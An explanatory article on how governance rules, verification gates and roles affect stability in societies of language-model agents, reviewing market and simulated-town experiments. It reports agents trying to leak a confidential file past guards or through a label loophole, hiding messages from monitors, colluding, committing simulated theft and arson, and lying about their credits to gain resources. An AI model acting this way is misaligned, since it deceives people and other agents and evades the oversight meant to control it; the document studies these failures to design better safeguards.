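# Governance, verification and roles in AI agent societies: whether structure makes them stable whatever the model

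## What structure, stability and independence from the model mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as sending a message, running code or making a payment, receives the result and chooses again. An agent society is a group of such agents that act repeatedly in a shared environment and affect one another's results. Companies and researchers build these societies to split up long tasks, to trade, or to simulate human communities. Their builders choose which language model or models the agents use and which rules govern them. Researchers disagree about how much each choice matters, and in particular about whether good rules can keep a society working whatever model its agents use.

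A publisher might hand its translation orders to a group of AI agents. A buyer agent picks another agent as contractor and agrees a price with it. The contractor delivers a translation, a reviewer agent compares it with the original, and a payer agent transfers the money from a monthly budget shared by all the orders. The publisher has made three structural choices in setting up even this ordinary arrangement.

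### The three structural choices

The governance type determines who has the power to decide. The publisher could let the buyer decide alone, send every order through a chain of reviewers, or have five agents vote. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, reduce the choice to who proposes, who reviews, who executes and how the group corrects errors. They sort the answers into four patterns. In a pipeline, work passes from one agent to the next. A gated pipeline adds reviewers who can send the work back. In an autonomous cluster, a coordinator assigns parts of the job to agents that work in parallel. In a consensus system, one agent proposes and the others vote.

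Verification means checking an agent's output or action before others rely on it. If the payer cannot pay for a translation until a reviewer approves it, the review is a gate. What the reviewer checks matters as much as whether a review happens. A reviewer that checks only that the file opens and has the right number of pages will approve a fluent mistranslation that a comparison with the original might catch.

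Role architecture is the division of tasks, information and permissions among the agents. The publisher could let one agent both choose the contractor and release the money, or it could split those powers. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Huan Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats the team as a design layer separate from the procedure (a debate, a vote, a plan) that combines the members' work. In its system, each role has a label for its responsibility, and at most one agent can be the accountable one.

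These choices overlap. Adding a reviewer to the translation group creates a new role and a new check, and if the reviewer can block payment, it also gives the reviewer some of the power to decide. If an experiment adds a reviewer and finds an improvement, that result alone doesn't show which of the three changes caused it.

### Rules, enforcement and agents

The standard vocabulary for this comes from economics. Douglass North (1992), in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, defined institutions as "the rules of the game in a society" and organisations as the players. In his account, institutions consist of formal rules, informal constraints such as norms, and the enforcement of both. Enforcement can come from the person the rule binds (a personal code of conduct), from the other party (retaliation), or from a third party such as a court.

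Suppose the publisher's rule is "no payment before approval". The payer's model might comply because its instructions contain the rule. A charter prompt consists of rules that agents receive only as text, with nothing that mechanically blocks a breach. The payment software might instead refuse any transfer that lacks an approval, which makes the rule executable. The publisher might also impose a sanction, a penalty applied to an agent after a breach. In all these cases the rule, its enforcement mechanism and the agent are separate, and "institution" here means the rule together with its enforcement mechanism.

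*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports an experiment that shows why the separation matters. A planning agent controlled a confidential file and could earn more by sending it to a specialist at another organisation, which the rules forbade without approval or an authorised clean-up of the file. The agent broke the rule in none of 384 episodes under a detailed charter prompt, and in none of 384 under a software guard that checked the file's original permissions. With the charter prompt it never tried to break the rule, but with the guard it tried in 51 episodes and the guard stopped it each time. Because the charter prompt's result depends on the models' willingness to follow text and the guard's doesn't, the guard seems safer if someone later swaps in a less obedient model.

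Executable rules can still have loopholes. Abdullah X also tested a guard that relied on the file's current label, which the agent could change. With the same software, 18.8% of episodes ended in a violation when DeepSeek V3.2 was the planner, and none did when GPT-4.1 Mini was.

An older dispute is about whether rules can be cleanly separated from players. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, contrast North's approach with one in which an institution is an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that each person keeps up because they expect the others to. Americans drive on the right mainly because everyone else does, and a law that put women on the right and men on the left would not work. Shepsle (2016), in *The Rules of the Game*, objects that North's approach leaves out players who break or rewrite the rules. His example is the US Senate, where a determined majority can set aside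 a procedure that the Senate itself adopted.

This matters for agent societies because the enforcer is often another agent. If only the payer's own model stops an early payment, changing the model also changes the enforcement, so "the same rule with a different model" no longer describes the comparison very well. The phrase is clearest when ordinary software applies the rule.

### Four measures of stability

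A stable group keeps functioning, limits its failures and recovers from shocks. Researchers measure this in at least four ways, and a group can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest is survival. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), which concerns agents that harvest a common resource, defines survival time as the number of steps before collapse:

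T = min { t : R(t) ≤ R_min or N_alive(t) < N }

R(t) is the remaining stock of the resource, R_min is the level that counts as collapse, N is the number of agents at the start and N_alive(t) is the number still active. The definition is strict because losing a single agent ends the measured time. For the publisher, the resource would be the shared budget, and a looser definition that tolerates losing one or two contractors would make more sense.

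The second measure is the failure rate, the share of orders or whole runs that go wrong. Estimating it takes more runs than many studies can carry out. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulated bank runs with five episodes for each combination of model and stabilising mechanism. A society that failed all five times could still, at 95% confidence, have a true success rate as high as 43%. The failure rate also counts a harmless timeout the same as a serious data leak, so *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recommends reporting how severe the failures are.

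The third is recovery from disruption, such as a contractor vanishing mid-order or a forged invoice getting through. A monthly total can miss differences in recovery, because two groups could finish the month with the same number of translations even though one stood still for a week. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) measures a group's decline and recovery over a whole run, and found human groups more resilient than groups of language-model agents under every disruption in the study. The platform *Emergence World* (2026) lets researchers stage a phishing attack or a sudden shortage and observe whether the damage spreads from one agent to the rest. Recovery is specific to the disruption, so a group that copes with a shortage may have no defence against fraud. *Framework to Analyze the Robustness of Social-ecological Systems from an Institutional Perspective*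 (Anderies, Janssen and Ostrom, 2004) proposed a way to identify such weak points in communities that depend on a natural resource.

The last measure is the spread of outcomes between runs of the same set-up. A publisher would rather have 80% of orders succeed every month than 100% in one month and 60% in the next. But a small spread means little on its own. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks that score agents by how well separate runs agree on the best action. When every action fails, all the actions tie at zero, so the runs agree almost perfectly and the agent looks stable.

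A group could pass all four tests and still produce a bad outcome, so stability and the quality of the outcome need separate measurements. Suppose the buyer and the contractors settle on double the going rate, and the budget is large enough to cover it. Orders arrive on time, the group recovers from shocks, and each month looks like the last. North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, thought such outcomes normal in human economies, because the people with the bargaining power write the formal rules, mostly to suit themselves, and a framework that rewards piracy will produce pirates. Greif and Kingston add that such rules last partly because the losers could in principle buy out the winners, but neither side can credibly promise to keep to the deal afterwards. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* points out that agents can do harm collectively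 even when each one is well aligned.

### How an experiment separates the rule from the model

The basic method is to change one thing at a time. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Yujiao Chen (2026) built a game in which three agents hold private resources and must together contribute enough to reach a threshold. One clause in the prompt states who drops out if they fall short: the poorest agent, the richest, a random one, one the group votes out, or everybody at the end. Chen first changed only that clause, keeping the agents, their goal and the starting positions fixed. Chen then kept the same five rules and changed the model that drives the agents, running seven models through the same 228 starting positions.

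New rules often bring extra computation, which can spoil this kind of comparison. Adding a reviewer means more calls to the model, and those calls might help even if the review itself is worthless. Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, writes performance as Y(e, I, m), where e is the task, I the institution and m the model's capability. To separate the institution's effect from that of extra computation, he measures the gain from adding the institution while m stays the same, then repeats the measurement with a sham version that keeps the workflow but breaks the signal the institution is supposed to use. He credits the institution only with the difference between the two gains.

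The other problem is that changing a team's structure can also change which model does the work, so an effect of the model can look like an effect of structure. Huan Chen and colleagues changed which member held the accountable role in teams whose members ran on different models. They found that this affected results only when it changed which model produced the final work.

Once an experiment has crossed several models with several rules, simple arithmetic splits each result into four terms:

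y = average + model effect + rule effect + interaction

Here is an invented example. The numbers are the percentage of translation orders that the publisher's group completes and pays correctly.

| | No review gate | Review gate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 76 | 58 |
| Model B | 72 | 84 | 78 |
| Average | 56 | 80 | 68 |

The overall average is 68. Model B's row averages 78, so its model effect is +10, and model A's is −10. The column with the gate averages 80, so the effect of having the gate is +12, and of not having it, −12. If these effects simply added, model B with the gate would score 68 + 10 + 12 = 90. It scores 84, and the 6-point shortfall is the interaction, the part of the result specific to this pairing of model and rule. The gate adds 36 points for model A and only 12 for model B, perhaps because model B leaves fewer mistakes to catch.

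Squaring the effects shows that the rule accounts for 51% of the variation in the table, the model for 36% and the interaction for 13%. These shares depend on which models and rules were chosen for the table. With two nearly identical models, the model's share would drop to almost zero. With few runs per cell, chance differences also show up as interaction. And a model that already scores 95 can gain only 5 more points, so a good rule will tend to appear to help weak models more.

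The interaction between structure and model can be large enough to reverse a structural change's effect. In Yujiao Chen's game, moving the loss from the poorest agent to the richest cut the share of agents eliminated from 48% to 9% when the agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, but raised it from 46% to 58% when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The average over the two models is a moderate improvement, which doesn't describe either result well.

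### Three readings of "independent of the model"

Someone who claims that a rule works independently of the model could mean that it helps on average, that it helps every model, or that it narrows the gap between models. These are different claims. Suppose the publisher tries four versions of the review gate, again with invented numbers:

| | Model A | Model B | Average change | Gap between models |
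|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 40 | 72 | | 32 |
| Gate 1 | 76 | 84 | +24 | 8 |
| Gate 2 | 76 | 66 | +15 | 10 |
| Gate 3 | 50 | 92 | +15 | 42 |
| Gate 4 | 30 | 30 | −26 | 0 |

Gate 1 satisfies all three readings. Gate 2 helps on average and narrows the gap between the models, partly by making model B worse. Gate 3 has the same average benefit as gate 2 and helps both models, but it makes the choice of model matter more. With gate 4, the choice of model makes no difference because both models fail equally often.

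The right reading depends on who is asking. A publisher that expects to replace its model next year, without knowing what the replacement will be, needs a rule that helps every model. That is also the hardest claim to support, because no experiment can include models that don't exist yet and a single counterexample refutes it. It is much easier to show that a rule helps models on average, but that gives the publisher much less assurance that the rule will help the replacement.

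The research divides roughly into three views of what most affects the outcome in an agent society. The first is that the rules matter most. For example, Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the agents and payoffs of a small market fixed and got very different results by changing only the rules of trade. The second is that the model matters most, and the main evidence for it comes from simulated towns that ran for fifteen days on *Emergence World*. Fei and colleagues hold the third view, that the fit between rules and model matters most, so the best structure changes with the model and the task.

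## The case that rules do most of the work

People who hold this view accept that the model matters, but they think an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what it can gain, what it can see and what the software lets it do. They also think a designer can control those things far more reliably than the inside of a language model. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest version of this argument. It argues that training can leave a model with goals its developers never intended, and that a capable model may override its written principles when they get in the way of a goal. Even agents that pass every individual check can drift into collusion once they interact repeatedly. The paper therefore proposes putting safeguards outside the agents, in rules and penalties that change the incentives they face as a group.

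*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper from a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, makes a more modest claim. It recommends evaluating the "model-in-institution", meaning a model together with the rules it works under, and proposes tests that vary both. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a similar programme in which matched populations of agents work under different institutions.

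### How well-behaved agents can do collective harm

Suppose ten agents share a server and each works for a different client. When the server is slow, an agent can resend its requests. This gives its own client 3 points, but it slows the server further and takes 1 point from each of the ten clients. Resending therefore gains the agent's client 3 − 1 = 2 points, whatever the other nine agents do, so an agent that faithfully serves its client will resend. If all ten do so, each client ends up with 3 − 10 = −7 points, even though no agent has disobeyed its instructions or deceived anyone.

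The position paper calls shared servers, codebases and databases of this kind "artificial commons". It predicts that agents will overuse them because current alignment techniques mostly teach a model to respond well to a human, which doesn't help much when agents share resources.

Making the agents better aligned would work in this example, provided all ten considered the other clients as well as their own. If one agent kept resending, its client would still gain 2 points and the other nine would each lose 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* argues more generally that nobody running an open system can assume every participant got the same moral instruction, or that the instruction will survive strong pressure to optimise. The case for relying on alignment is stronger in a closed group, such as the publisher's translation agents, where one owner writes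 all the instructions.

*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, an INSEAD working paper, provides some evidence that real failures are organisational. It takes an existing catalogue of failures, drawn from 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems, and sorts them almost perfectly into problems that any organisation has to solve. But that doesn't tell us much about the remedy, because a better model might still fix an organisational problem such as a failure to pass on information.

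### Changing the payoffs

Pierucci and colleagues put their proposal in the language of game theory. If u is what agent i gets from a combination of actions a, an institution changes it to

uᴵ(a) = u(a) − S(a)

where S is the sanction for breaking the rules. If S is larger than the most any agent could gain by a breach, no agent profits from breaking the rules while the others keep them. In the server example, any penalty above 2 points is enough.

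The proposed way to apply the sanctions is a "governance graph", a public map of the statuses an agent can have (for example active, warned, fined and suspended) and what moves it from one to another. One program checks the agents' logs for forbidden actions and another imposes the consequences. Since the programs use only observable behaviour, the same graph can govern any kind of agent.

They also claim that verifying the graph scales better than inspecting the agents. Ruling out harmful interactions by inspection would require checking every pair of agents, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 agents. A designer has to verify the graph only once, and after that the monitoring work grows in proportion to the number of agents.

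The weak point is detection, because if the monitor catches a breach with probability p, the expected penalty is only p × S. If it catches one resend in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8 points instead of 2. And p depends on the model, since a more capable one may be better at hiding what it does. Pierucci and colleagues themselves cite research in which language models exchanged hidden messages that monitors missed. Detecting collusion also requires comparing agents, which brings back some of the pairwise checking that the graph was supposed to avoid.

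The formula has two further limits. It covers an agent that breaks the rules alone, whereas the members of a price cartel break them together (a companion experiment tests the framework on price collusion). It also assumes that agents respond to payoffs, but a language model that reads about a fine may not act as if the fine matters.

### Markets full of random traders

The classic evidence for this view long predates language models. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that named prices at random. The market was a continuous double auction, in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid meets an ask. Gode and Sunder measured the market's efficiency, which is the traders' total gains as a share of the maximum possible.

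*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's experiment, which had twelve traders, prices from 1 to 200 and five patterns of supply and demand. One type of program picked any price in that range at random. The other also picked at random, but never a price at which it would lose money. Markets of the second type reached about 99% efficiency, roughly the same as markets of business students. Without the no-loss constraint, efficiency was 90% or less. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder recalls that he and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result and found many bugs, but none that changed it.

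A simplified auction helps to explain what is going on. One unit is for sale and costs the seller nothing. One buyer values it at 1, and a large crowd of other buyers value it at some lower amount β. Everyone bids a random amount between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With a large crowd, somebody will bid very close to β, so the first buyer wins only by bidding above β, which happens with probability 1 − β. When the unit goes to someone in the crowd instead, the market loses 1 − β of value. Therefore

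expected efficiency = 1 − β(1 − β)

This is lowest when β is ½, where it equals 75%. If the crowd values the good at far less than the first buyer, a mistake loses a lot of value but rarely happens. Mistakes are common when the crowd values it nearly as much, but each one loses little. The rule that the highest bid wins therefore prevents most of the damage even though the traders don't weigh up their choices.

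Sunder reports how much other rules add to efficiency when traders act at random. Handing out goods without prices can push efficiency towards zero. Making bids binding and giving priority to the best price guarantees the 75% above. Letting sellers name prices too raises the guaranteed minimum to 81% if traders can keep trying, but with only one round of offers the minimum is 50%. These are worst cases, so an ordinary market can do much better. Collecting all the bids and asks before matching them raises efficiency further but slows trading.

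### A rule of the market or a trait of the trader?

The result depends on the no-loss constraint, and economists disagree about whether that constraint is a rule. Gode and Sunder called it a budget constraint imposed by the market. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that a market can stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because the organisers don't know that value. To enforce such a rule, they would have to interrogate buyers and confiscate their spare cash. On their view, the constraint is part of the traders' own rationality, and since efficiency drops without it, the traders' behaviour matters.

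In other words, the "zero-intelligence" traders had a little intelligence. Sunder nearly concedes this in his later account, where he assumes that traders have the judgement to avoid losses, though he considers this requirement so weak that it hardly differs from a market rule.

For AI agents, whether software can enforce the no-loss constraint depends on who runs the market. The publisher knows the most it will pay for a translation, so it can have its payment software reject anything higher, whatever model the buyer agent uses. The operator of an open marketplace can't do this because it doesn't know the limits of other people's agents.

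Gjerstad and Shachat also show that prices never settled in the markets with random traders. The typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53, against 1.70 with human traders and 1.74 with programs that did simple learning. So even if the rules produce efficient trades, they don't by themselves produce a stable price. Ladley cites a criticism by Cliff and Bruten, who found that random traders resemble human ones only when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical.

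*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) nonetheless argues that if good rules can make a market of random traders efficient, they should matter even more when the traders are opaque software. But language models can do worse than random traders seem to. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) put eleven buyers and eleven sellers in a continuous double auction modelled on a 1962 experiment with people. They ran it ten times with each of three models, with five rounds per run. Average efficiency per round ranged from 36% to 67% with GPT-5.4, from 58% to 83% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 79% to 91% with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

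The GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time, and the round ended before buyers' and sellers' prices met. Random traders avoid this problem because they have no strategy, so their prices jump around until two of them cross. The comparison with the 99% figure is loose, since the two markets had different values and costs, and the software in the newer experiment allowed loss-making trades. Still, the result is a serious problem for the view that a well-designed auction will work with any traders. Requiring larger price steps might well fix the slow bargaining, but that would be fitting the rule to the model.

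### Five trading rules and four models

The random traders show what one set of rules can do with very simple agents. Chupilkin compared several sets of rules with language models as the traders. His market had four buyers, who valued the good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers, whose costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade once per period. The best possible outcome is three trades, with a total gain of 70 + 45 + 5 = 120.

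Each agent knew its own value or cost and the public history of earlier periods. Agents were instructed not to trade at a loss, and the software enforced this by lowering any bid above the buyer's value to that value and raising any ask below the seller's cost to that cost. The models were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Chupilkin ran each of the four models under each of the five rules in ten separate markets of five periods each, for a total of 1,000 observations.

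| Rule | How trades happen | Efficiency | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept an offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | Sellers post prices, and each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 |
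| Posted bid | Buyers post prices, and each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bargaining | Random pairs, with one proposal from each side | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The rules also changed who benefited. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. In both cases, most of the gains went to the side that did not set the prices. The two rules are almost equally efficient, so measuring efficiency alone would miss this difference.

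Random pairing accounts for some of the gap between the rules. With these values and costs, it caps bargaining at an expected 84.4% efficiency even if every pair that could gain from a trade makes one, because it often matches a high-value buyer with a high-cost seller. The double auction was also a restricted version, since each agent arrived only once per period and couldn't return with a better offer. The call market had the advantage, which Sunder describes, of collecting all the prices before matching them. It's hard to say how much the models contributed to its 88.6%, because Chupilkin didn't run random traders under the same rules.

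In the call market, an agent only has to name one reasonable price, and the software does the rest. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) offers similar evidence from matching markets, which pair up participants according to their stated preferences. When language-model agents took part in these markets, the results came closer to what the designer intended if the rule was strategy-proof, meaning that no participant could do better by misstating its preferences.

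### How much is the rule and how much is the model?

The averages above hide large differences between the models. These are Chupilkin's efficiency figures for each pairing, with the averages added:

| | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Posted offer | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Posted bid | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
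| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | 69.8 |

On average, the choice of rule matters somewhat more than the choice of model. The average differs by up to 32 points between rules (bargaining and the call market) and by up to 24 points between models (Claude Sonnet and GPT-5).

Now take Gemini in the double auction. The separate effects of model and rule would put it at about 70.5, but it scores 35.2, an interaction of −35.3 points. Splitting all twenty results in the same way gives these shares, with a second version that leaves Gemini out:

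| | Sum of squares | Share of variation | Share without Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2,234 | 32.3% | 59% |
| Model | 1,510 | 21.9% | 33% |
| Interaction | 3,161 | 45.8% | 8% |

The interaction between rule and model accounts for more of the variation than either one alone. But about three quarters of that interaction comes from three of the twenty pairings: Gemini in the double auction, Gemini in bargaining and Claude Sonnet in the double auction. Without Gemini, the rule accounts for well over half of the variation and the interaction nearly vanishes. A researcher who tested only the other three models could reasonably have concluded that the rule explains most of the variation and that its interaction with the model hardly matters.

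The gap between 32% and 22% also overstates the rule's lead over the model, because there were five rules and only four models, which gave the rules more chances to differ. Dividing each sum of squares by the number of independent comparisons (four for rules, three for models) gives 558 for the rules and 503 for the models, so the two are close.

The test is stricter for someone who plans to switch to a new model, because the rule's effect has to be large compared with how much it varies from model to model. The same division gives 263 for that variation (the interaction), so the rule's effect is about 2.1 times as large. A standard statistical test requires a ratio of about 3.3 to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, and four models are too few to settle whether the effect would carry over to a new one.

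The results still give some solid support to the case for rules. The call market beat both posted-price rules and bargaining with all four models. Its lead over bargaining ranged from 19 points (Gemini) to 41 points (GPT-5). The call market's advantage over these rules therefore meets the strictest of the three readings of "independent of the model", at least for the models in the experiment. The exception is the double auction, which beat the call market by almost 18 points with Claude Sonnet.

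Chupilkin's conclusion is more cautious than the view his experiment supports. He says the rules changed outcomes by amounts comparable to large differences between models, and that researchers should study rules and models together. He also notes that he tested only one pattern of supply and demand, with short prompts.

### Scores, reviews and names

*House Rules* reports on a test environment that combines a poker tournament, a market where agents sell one another code, and a public chat channel. Across 39 runs and some additional controlled comparisons, changes to the rules caused the largest shifts in the agents' behaviour.

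One change was to score agents by where they finished in the tournament. In poker, "laddering" means playing safe to outlast opponents and finish a few places higher. Under this scoring, extreme laddering appeared in 19 of 291 cases, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. The agents were presumably responding to what the score rewarded, as Pierucci and colleagues would expect.

In the code market, removing public reviews while keeping the same cooperative prompt cut purchases over three hours from 12.2 to 2.5. When buyers no longer had to pay and sellers still earned the price, purchases rose from 12.2 to 32.0. The review result is more interesting because it suggests that agents use information about quality when they have it. Agents unsurprisingly take more code when it's free, and more purchases don't necessarily mean a better market.

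There is very little evidence on how agents behave when they can see each other's identities. When agents could see which model family the others belonged to, one proposed coordinating with another that ran on the same model, but got no answer. This shows how displaying a name can give agents a way to look for allies, but one event isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

### What software can guarantee

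A narrower version of the claim has better support, namely that rules can guarantee certain things never happen, even if the model determines how much gets done. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated settlement where five agents haul ore and draw water. A central ledger checks every attempted action against the actual state of the world and refuses the invalid ones. The researchers disabled parts of the agents' decision-making, shut agents down mid-task and fed them false information. They also replaced all the original agents, which were conventional programs, with a language model.

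In the experiment with false information, the agents that trusted it wasted roughly 900 actions per run. But the ledger rejected all 5,455 of the resulting attempts, and five properties that the researchers had specified in advance held in every run. For instance, the ledger never accepted the same work twice or recorded an unfinished job as done. Similarly, in Abdullah X's experiment with a shared resource, telling agents the numerical limit changed how much they asked for, but the software applied the same limit either way.

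For the publisher, this would mean that software could reliably prevent double payments with any of these agents, but couldn't ensure that the translations arrive on time. Even the claim about payments is limited, because Marsden and colleagues tested agents that were impaired, misinformed or simply different, in a single simulated world, and none was a capable agent trying to get around the ledger.

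## The case that the model does most of the work

A written rule has no effect until an agent reads it, decides that it applies and acts on it. Agents also have to defend it, for example by reporting a thief or voting down an amendment that would legalise theft. All of this depends on the model, so the same constitution could produce an orderly society with one model and a ruined one with another. If that is right, a builder with limited time should spend it on choosing or training the model instead of drafting better rules.

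Marsden and colleagues built a ledger that refused every invalid action. A good objection is that software can refuse an action only if somebody foresaw it and wrote a check for it. Suppose the publisher's contractor is halfway through a translation when it notices that the document contains stolen medical records. No payment rule covers this, so the outcome depends on whether the agent stops and asks.

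Agents may also write the rules themselves. Shepsle criticized theories that leave out players who rewrite the rules. His criticism applies even more to a society of agents that can amend its own constitution, because the model partly determines its rules.

### Five towns under the same laws

The main evidence comes from *Emergence World*, a study by Emergence AI, a New York company that develops AI agents. The company ran five copies of a simulated town, each with ten agents, for up to fifteen days. Every town had the same ten roles (such as scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist), the same laws and starting resources, and the same set of about 120 tools. Any agent could propose a law or a constitutional amendment, which passed if 70% of the agents supported it. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

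Agents had to spend credits to recharge their energy, which drained constantly. Each agent started with three credits and could get more by stealing them or by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on who deserved a grant.

The table combines figures from the paper and from the company's launch post for *Emergence World*. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. Confirmed lies are false statements that the researchers checked against the town's records.

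| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals and votes | New constitutional articles | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 332 votes, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, 55–85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (after about 4 days) | 183 | Few proposals, high approval | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (within 7 days) | 2 | Some proposals, no votes | 0 | 0 |
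| Mixed | 3 | 352 | Many votes, around 55% in favour | 15 | 12 |

Some of these numbers are uncertain. The launch post gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The two sources also differ on whether the Claude town or the mixed town voted more.

In the Grok town, fighting broke out within hours, and five agents had broken the law by the end of the first day. The town passed some laws, but according to heise's *Research simulation*, nobody obeyed them. The GPT-5-mini agents were almost entirely peaceful but failed to look after themselves. All the agents in Gemini's town survived two weeks of constant crime.

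Agents in this simulation die only if they run out of energy or the town votes to remove them, so the Grok agents' punches couldn't have killed anyone. The violent Grok town and the peaceful GPT-5-mini town therefore probably both died out because their agents ran out of energy.

### Laws that were only text

The software did enforce some limits. An agent had to be at the town hall to vote and close to its victim to steal. No proposal could pass below the 70% threshold, and no tool could alter the record of credits.

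The software did not block theft, violence or arson. Each crime had its own tool, which worked whenever an agent in the right place used it. The bans appeared only in the agents' prompts and the tools' descriptions, so for these crimes the town had a charter prompt but no executable rule. Other agents had to organise any punishment themselves.

The text also gave agents conflicting guidance. The prompt described physical violence as criminal, but it also listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore an agent's "influence", one of its four basic needs. The intelligence specialist's role included the instruction "Take what you can", and the conflict mediator's role recommended physical confrontations. The arson tool came with a warning to use it only if the agent's character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

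So the towns partly measured how each model resolves contradictory instructions. Models do differ in this, and the difference matters because instructions are often contradictory in practice too. But it is narrower than a difference in their general tendency towards order or crime.

The prompts also differed slightly across towns because each named the model behind the agent, and an agent told it was Grok might have played up to Grok's reputation. The researchers chose cheaper models and ran Grok in a non-reasoning mode, so a stronger model from the same company might behave differently.

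### Order without much dissent

The Claude town was the only one that kept its population and stayed peaceful. But its votes were so one-sided that the launch post compares them to a rubber stamp. The agents' prompt had asked them to consider each proposal critically and not to vote for everything. They don't seem to have taken this advice very seriously, although they followed the ban on violence perfectly.

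The voting rule may have hidden some disagreement. A proposal passed as soon as it reached 70% support, and the proposer's support counted automatically, so it needed only six more votes. Agents cast an average of 5.7 votes per proposal (332 divided by 58), so about three agents typically didn't vote, and some of them might have been opposed. Still, only about seven of the 332 votes opposed a proposal. Gemini's town had much more dissent under the same rule, so the rule can't be the whole explanation.

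Perhaps the proposals were good. One early law required public research claims to be testable, which is hard to object to. The more worrying possibility is that ten copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy overlooks a flaw in a proposal, the other nine probably will too, so a vote among them is a weak check.

The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies of any town, with 18. Agents told others that they had no credits left and were about to shut down, when records showed that they still had credits. The count exaggerates the number of separate incidents, because one plea sent to five agents counts as five lies. All 29 messages that the researchers' classifier flagged in this town came from about six episodes, and 11 of them were part of openly declared experiments in deception. Still, the lies show that a crime count of zero is not enough to call a town well behaved.

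### How Claude and Grok changed in mixed company

The mixed town had two agents on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The launch post cites Claude's behaviour there as evidence that a safe agent can pick up bad norms from its neighbours. In a news report on the study, Donmez (2026) wrote that the Claude agents began engaging in "theft, coercion, and other misconduct".

The evidence for a gradual slide into crime is three actions out of 8,168, all by one Claude agent, Kade. A Gemini agent, Flora, had burned down Kade's home and set fire to the library twice. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent broke no laws. Kade's actions look more like retaliation than a gradual slide, and three are too few to rule out chance.

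Grok changed far more, and for the better. These are the shares of all actions that broke the law:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The last column supports the view that the model matters most. Under the same laws and in the same town, the Gemini agents offended about a hundred times as often as the Claude agents. The Grok row counts against that view, because the rate fell by about 90% even though the model stayed the same. In the all-Grok town, one punch tended to set off a chain of revenge, so the drop may have come from having neighbours who were less likely to hit back.

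Agents on the same model also differed. Flora broke the law in 7.8% of its actions, but another Gemini agent, Anchor, did so in only 0.6%. They had different roles and experiences in the town, and with at most three agents per model, it's hard to separate those influences from the model's.

### Why the towns can't rank models above rules

The study started all five towns with the same constitution and the same 70% threshold, so comparing them shows how much the model matters under those rules, but not how much the rules matter.

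With only one set of rules, the rule effect in the earlier formula becomes part of the average, and any interaction looks like part of the model effect. In the invented translation example, a publisher that tested its group only without a review gate would see a 32-point gap between the models and might well conclude that the choice of model was what mattered. Adding the gate shrinks that gap to 8 points.

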